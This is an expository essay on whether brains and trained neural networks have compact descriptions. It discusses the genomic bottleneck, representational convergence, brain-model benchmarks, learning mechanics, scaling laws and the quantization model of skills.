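Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain, like a network, takes in information from the world and stores it as changes to a great many connections. If this information makes a trained network hard to compress, it should do the same to a brain. They add that an image-recognition network must be far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment on it. These advantages make the network easier to investigate, but they don't show which of the two has the shorter account.

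Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that strong modularity, approximate linearity and high noise might make brains easier to understand. Researchers could describe a modular brain one part at a time. In an approximately linear brain, the effects of separate inputs would add together. Noise would limit how much the exact strength of a connection could matter, so a description could round that strength off. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that some behaviours should be easy to model because the relevant part of the world is simple, such as the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head. Their argument therefore applies mainly to abilities that depend on a lot of learned detail, such as recognising objects.

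### What researchers can measure and change

An experimenter can run an artificial network on the same input as often as necessary, get the same activations each time, change one weight and then restore it. Nobody can do this with a living brain, whose responses vary from trial to trial and whose connections change with experience. Better access makes a compact account easier to find but doesn't affect whether one exists. Failure to find one for a brain is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than the same failure for an artificial network, which researchers can search much more thoroughly.

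A connectome leaves out information that could affect the length of the account. Synaptic strengths probably add little to that length. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that it takes about 37 bits to specify which of the human brain's 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to. Specifying the synapse's strength would take only a few more bits, partly because synapses are noisy.

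The properties of biological neurons make a compact account of a brain somewhat less likely. Most units in an artificial network follow the same simple rule, such as ReLU. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) points out that biological neurons come in many types, respond to particular transmitters, and have very different dynamics from artificial units. An account of a brain has to describe each type, but it can apply one description to every neuron of that type, as Lappalainen and colleagues did in their model of the fly's visual system.

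Chemical modulation also counts against a compact account, because the same wiring can do different things in different chemical states. The account needs only a few versions if a few chemicals switch the whole brain between a few modes, but it may need far more if a hundred neuropeptides act in many different combinations.

Ongoing learning is a greater obstacle to describing an individual brain. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Hasson and colleagues note that a brain keeps adjusting its synapses throughout life, with no strict separation between training and testing, so a list of its connections soon goes out of date. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Learning rules may well have a short description, but, like a training script, they would not explain what a particular brain does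 after learning.

### A genome too small for the wiring diagram

Brains also differ from artificial networks in how they get their initial wiring. Zador compares the information in the human genome with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. With 10^11 neurons and at least 1,000 synapses on each, the list needs about

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

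The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. At two bits each, they hold 6 billion bits, so the genome is about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if all of it described the brain. But the worm has only about 7,000 synapses, which need about 58,000 bits at 8.2 bits each, so its genome could specify every connection.

In larger animals, the genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. Zador argues that these rules account for much of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genetic information behind such behaviours has to fit in the genome, which makes a compact account of innate circuits more likely. One way to save space is to repeat the same circuit.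 Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, consists largely of copies of one basic circuit, and Zador notes that the wiring of the visual and auditory areas is quite similar.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) tests this idea in artificial networks by treating the genome as a lossy compression of the weights. An inner loop represents learning during one lifetime, an outer loop represents evolution, and little information passes between them. The results suggest that this restriction favours simple, reusable circuit patterns. Ordinary training has no such restriction. Even when engineers start one network from another trained network, they typically copy most or all of its weights. An artificial network could therefore be less orderly than a brain that does the same job, just as the trained copy of the skull network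 was less orderly than the evolved original.

But the small genome doesn't guarantee a compact account. Zador gives another example of a short rule that specifies a network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it best. A short set of growth rules might likewise produce circuits whose computations nobody can summarise.

The genome also places no direct limit on how much an animal learns. Rats, for example, have place cells, which are neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular location. Young rats form them the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but the cells form new maps in each new environment. The mechanism for making maps might have a short description even if the maps need a long one, much as the retrieval rule in the networks of Allen-Zhu and Li is simpler to describe than the biographies they store.

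### Whether different systems form the same representations

If brains and artificial networks represented the world in the same way, findings about one might apply to the other despite these differences. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they reported that measured similarity between networks rose with capability.

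Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of these measures also rise for irrelevant reasons. Wider layers get higher scores by chance when there are few inputs to compare. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its response to one image was compared with the other network's response to an unrelated text, and recalculated the score many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of such scores exceed and converted the real score $s$ to

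$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two small networks score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The corrected scores are 0.33 for the small networks and 0.20 for the large ones, so the large networks score higher only before the correction.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them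 or on the overall arrangement.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the last part. For each network, they connected all the inputs using links with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks share. This agreement concerns the overall arrangement, and it also tended to rise with capability after the correction. It weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well. But that requirement can be very strict. Under their intermediate setting, a shared link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. How far networks converge therefore depends on what the measure compares and how much disagreement it tolerates.

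Even strong agreement between networks' representations would not show that the networks compute in the same way. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but add them by different methods. Shared representations may make it easier to describe what many networks store, but each network still needs its own account of how it uses that information.

Networks trained to label photographs predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex better than other models do, and some researchers call them the best available models of human vision. The Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that a network can predict these well while using a different mechanism from the brain's, just as a digital clock can predict the time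 on a mechanical one.

In one of the studies behind Brain-Score, researchers recorded neural activity in two macaques looking at thousands of pictures of objects that varied in size, position and orientation. Brain-Score averages over this variation, so its results don't show whether a network handles size or orientation as the monkeys do. In another set of images, faces are similar in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network that relied on texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and they argue that current networks explain almost none of psychology's findings from such experiments.

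Replies in the same journal accept much of this criticism. *Thinking beyond the ventral stream* (Summerfield and Thompson, 2023) agrees that networks often miss known constraints on perception, but recommends keeping deep learning and using tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as preparing skilled actions. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that networks' strategies diverge further from human ones as the networks grow. Larger networks may therefore be growing more alike in some respects while becoming less like people in others.

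*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports that people and networks behaved alike when researchers varied the energy of a visual stimulus, but suggests that the similarity may come from the stimulus and not from a shared mechanism. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) points out that nobody knows the brain's neural code, so a network that predicts firing rates may be matching a side effect of what the brain computes.

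### Fitting the world without simple rules

Hasson and colleagues think that brains and networks are alike in a more general way, which they call direct fit. Both adjust a vast number of connections until their output suits the world, without having to discover the rules that produced the data. Both then handle new cases by interpolation, relating each one to similar cases from past experience. Evolution likewise produces well-adapted organisms without any understanding of why their designs work.

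Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in this range very well but failed outside it, where the formula for a sine wave would still have worked. They then replaced the curve outside the original range with an arbitrary path and trained the same network on the wider range. It fitted the whole curve, which no simple formula describes.

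Hasson and colleagues infer that interpretable rules inside a network are by-products of regular data, and that the network doesn't use them to go beyond its experience. They call networks "glass boxes" because people already understand their architectures, learning rules and objectives. Later work supports the idea that fitting can be enough to learn complex abilities. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) trained networks on visual experience like that of human adults or newborn chicks. The larger networks learned to perceive shape, but the smallest largely failed.

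However, the glass-box argument is about how networks come about, not what they do after training. Direct fit is also compatible with a compact account of behaviour. Between −5 and 5, the formula for a sine wave closely predicts the first network's output, even if the network doesn't contain the formula. The network trained on the arbitrary curve has no such summary. Both networks learned by direct fit, so the difference in the length of their descriptions comes from the data.

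Some networks also learn rules that are more than by-products. The modular addition network depended on the waves in its formula. It received the numbers as unrelated symbols and could not relate one sum to similar ones until it had learned to arrange the numbers on circles. A program that Michaud and colleagues extracted from another network adds binary numbers of any length, which goes beyond any finite set of examples. These cases show that direct fit does not describe all trained networks, but they involve small networks trained on regular tasks, so they don't settle what happens in large ones.

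The thesis is also harder to defend for brains because it depends on dense sampling, meaning many varied examples. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. GPT-2, the language model they discuss, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which is nearly 7 billion words at six bytes a word. A child who heard five million words a year would need more than 1,300 years to hear that many. Children also learn from what they see and do, and Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution may give the brain a strong head start. But if Zador is right that much of an animal's behaviour is innate, most of the fitting happened over generations, and its results had to pass through the genome. Brains would then have had a pressure towards compact wiring that ordinary artificial networks lack.

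### Lessons that carry over

Brains and artificial networks both need to store arbitrary facts, because that need depends on what a system knows and not on how it is built. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A complete account of a speaker's knowledge has to contain that information whether synapses or artificial weights store it.

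The same standards of evidence also apply to research on artificial networks and on brains. In both fields, a good prediction is weak evidence for a mechanism if a scrambled or untrained system can produce it too.

A conclusion about how long a description an artificial network needs does not carry over to brains. A language model might need a long description partly because of how engineers trained it, while a brain might need one because of its chemistry or its lifetime of learning. Particular mechanisms carry over only as hypotheses to test, and they are most likely to hold where both systems face the same regularity in the world. For example, an object looks much the same wherever it appears in view. Convolutional networks, whose design drew partly on studies of the visual cortex, apply the same weights at every position in an image. The fly's visual system similarly repeats one circuit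 across the eye, so a description of either system can give the repeated part once.

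## Simple laws of training and aggregate performance

Lillicrap and Kording advised researchers to look for short rules in how networks learn instead of in what they have learned. Simon and colleagues, who have a more developed programme of this kind, argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict quantities such as a network's average error and broad statistics of its weights. They consider a theory that tracks every parameter of a practical network almost hopeless. If they are right, compact accounts exist, but they describe training and average performance rather than circuits.

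### Evidence for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Very large networks can also be easier to describe than small ones, because with enough neurons in a layer, a theory can treat them as a population, like the particles of a gas. Some measurements of realistic networks obey simple laws. Theorists can calculate how certain settings should change with size, so engineers can find a good step size on a narrow transformer and reuse it on a much wider one. Finally, networks of different designs often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. (The evidence that networks' internal representations converge is more disputed, as the previous section described.)

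One simple law concerns curvature, which measures how sharply the error bends upwards as the weights move away from a low point. If the curvature is λ and the step size is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the low point by 1 − ηλ. With a step size of 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives −0.5, so the weights overshoot but get closer each time. A curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so they move further away with every step. The weights get closer only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops at that value, but they cannot explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

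The standard solvable case is the deep linear network, a stack of layers with the nonlinear functions removed. The smallest version has two weights and gives the output $w_1w_2x$ for the input $x$. Suppose that the right output is $sx$, and let $a$ stand for $w_1w_2$. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, then with time measured in suitable units,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

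where $a_0$ is the starting value of $a$. Progress is slow while $a$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. From a start of 0.001, a network with $s = 3$ gets halfway at time 1.33. A network with $s = 1$ has covered only about 1% of the distance by then, and gets halfway at time 3.45.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of larger linear networks can split into independent parts that each follow an equation of this kind. This requires suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The strengths $s$ come from the data, so a short list of numbers is enough to predict what the network will learn, in what order and when. Nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones too, but the exact solution doesn't apply to them. A linear network can't learn modular addition, because stacking linear layers only gives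 another linear function.

### Physics, biology and the sceptics

Simon and colleagues describe learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They concede that their theory alone is too low-level to deal with meaning. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, so someone still has to examine the network to learn how it does this. Learning mechanics could test the assumptions of interpretability research, such as that only a few features matter on any one input, and explain how circuits form during training. Interpretability research would supply findings for the theory to explain, such as the waves in modular addition networks.

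Simon and colleagues also reply to several objections. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They answer that most of the networks worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another is that solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. They agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but point out that theories of small parts, such as the rule for step sizes, are already useful. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues reply that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee those systems.

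The objection that matters most for a compact account is that researchers need a theory of data, not of networks. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both, and leave open whether a few statistics of the data determine what a network learns. If they do, the whole theory could be short. Otherwise, the theory would be short only if it left out the data, just as the training recipe for a language model is short only if it leaves out the training text.

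### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known simple laws are scaling laws, which relate a model's average loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with plenty of data,

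$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that handle vocabulary and word position. The formula gives a loss of 2.50 for 500 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Doubling the size thus lowers the loss by about 5% and raises the typical probability of the right token from 8.2% to 9.3%.

This account is very compact, since two fitted numbers summarise the average loss of a whole family of models. It works partly because the models' internal layout hardly affects the average. In one comparison, a six-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. But for the same reason, the law can't explain how a model reaches its answers. Two models with equal average loss may do well on different texts, and the law doesn't predict what a model will answer to 36 + 59 or whether the answer will be right.

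The law also holds only over a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local empirical models instead of universal theorems, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that their form and coefficients can depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

### Many skills with a long tail

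Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation that connects the smooth law to the contents of a network. (Eric Michaud later led the work on turning small networks into programs.) They suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of use falls as a power of a quantum's rank $k$:

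$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose each piece of text needs one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss there by a fixed amount. After a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, the remaining avoidable loss comes from all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if the network had learned every quantum. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss also falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is a scaling law. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the loss averaged over many skills falls smoothly.

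Michaud and colleagues write that, on this hypothesis, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". To halve the avoidable loss, a network needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many quanta, where $\alpha$ is the exponent. The same calculation applies to an imagined list of rules for playing Go well, if the value of the rules declines in the same way.

The published exponents give very different answers. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is 0.076, and Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different formula, which also includes the number of training tokens $D$. With the constants that *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) quotes, it is

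$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

| Exponent | Loss it describes | Quanta needed to halve that loss | Quanta needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 (Kaplan) | All of it | 9,000 times as many | 14 trillion times as many |
| 0.083 (Pythia) | All of it | 4,200 times as many | 1 trillion times as many |
| 0.34 (Hoffmann) | The part due to limited size | 8 times as many | 900 times as many |

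### Why the exponents differ

Most of the difference can come from the constant term 1.69, which estimates the loss that no model could avoid because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no such term, although they acknowledge that the loss must level off eventually. With unlimited data, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.46 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.04 for one with a billion. Subtracting 1.69 leaves 0.77 and 0.35, a fall consistent with an exponent of 0.34. Leaving out the constant term and fitting a power law to the two total losses would give an exponent of 0.081, close to the other published values. The same mistake between one billion and ten billion parameters would give 0.043.

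The choice of formula similarly affects laws for computation. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fits a formula with a floor and reports an exponent of about 0.1, twice the value Kaplan and colleagues found. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that the Kaplan and Chinchilla groups also counted computation differently.

The quantization model concerns loss above a floor, so 0.34 is the better exponent, and the factor of 9,000 is probably far too high. If the floor is 1.69, no number of quanta could halve a total loss of 2.46. However, the floor is an estimate from the same fit, and a different floor would change the exponent. Even the factor of eight implies a long tail, because cutting the loss above the floor to an eighth takes three halvings, or about 450 times as many quanta.

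These factors don't give the length of the list, because the exponent gives only ratios. A list that grows eightfold would still fit on a page if it started with ten quanta, but not if it started with a million. The model's assumption that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters is more of a problem for a compact account. It implies that a network ten times as large has ten times as many quanta, so the list grows in proportion to the weights. The list could still be much shorter than the weights if each entry needed only a few words. Many quanta might also share part of their description, as stored birthdays share a retrieval rule.

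### Evidence that networks learn in discrete steps

Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, which appear with power-law frequencies. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones at three fixed places in a 100-bit string is odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. But the loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected.

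The evidence from language models is much weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They interpret the latter pattern as many quanta contributing to one prediction, but acknowledge that a gradual process may be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

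Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta directly by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups whose predictions seemed to depend on similar weights. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. Their exponent of 0.083 predicts −1.08, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent would predict −1.34. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this measurement can't distinguish a factor of thousands from a factor of eight. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave −1.1.

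Later work has questioned both the discreteness and the timing of learning in the quantization model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks build up internal features gradually before they suddenly master a task, much as the modular addition network did. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model with a formula in which parameters and distinct training text jointly limit the number of quanta, whereas Michaud and colleagues had treated them as separate limits.

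### Scaling laws without skills

Other theories derive scaling laws without any list of skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from how text depends on earlier text. Suppose that correlations between tokens $n$ places apart shrink as $n^{-\beta}$. A model then needs about $n^{2\beta}$ training tokens to detect them, so $P$ tokens let it make use of context up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the avoidable loss falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ with the length of usable context, it falls with the amount of training data as

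$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The prediction needs no further fitted numbers, although the paper estimates γ from the losses of trained models and not from the text alone.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features in superposition. This part is inversely proportional to the network's width. Another part falls because successive layers average out errors. If these two effects are the main reason larger models do better, the models improve largely by representing and computing the same things more precisely. We could then infer little from the scaling exponent about how many rules a model contains.

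### Skills that build on one another

Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, but one skill can make another easier to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give the example of computing $x^8$, which is easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers. In their version, a network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, given what it has already learned.

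They tested this on bit-string tasks in which some answers depend on the answers to simpler "parent" tasks. When the dependent tasks were only 1.1 times as common as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the dependent tasks first, apparently by a direct route. The mix of training data can therefore determine whether a network learns shared parts or separate shortcuts for the same tasks, and separate shortcuts make the list longer. In other experiments, where Minniti and colleagues set the frequencies themselves, the measured exponents for model size were within 6% of the predicted ones, while those for data were off by 10% to 27%.

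Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". From its changes during training, they identified 13 candidate quanta and built a simpler model from them. This model has 36% as many parameters as the transformer and agrees with 84.7% of its word-by-word predictions. A program they wrote by hand for the same task has only 20 subroutines. Using a network built from this program to guide another transformer's training raised the share of numbers that transformer named correctly from 84.9% to 94.7%. The program is a much shorter account of the task than the model they recovered, but it doesn't describe how the original transformer names numbers. They have not yet tried their method on a model of ordinary text, for which nobody has such a program.
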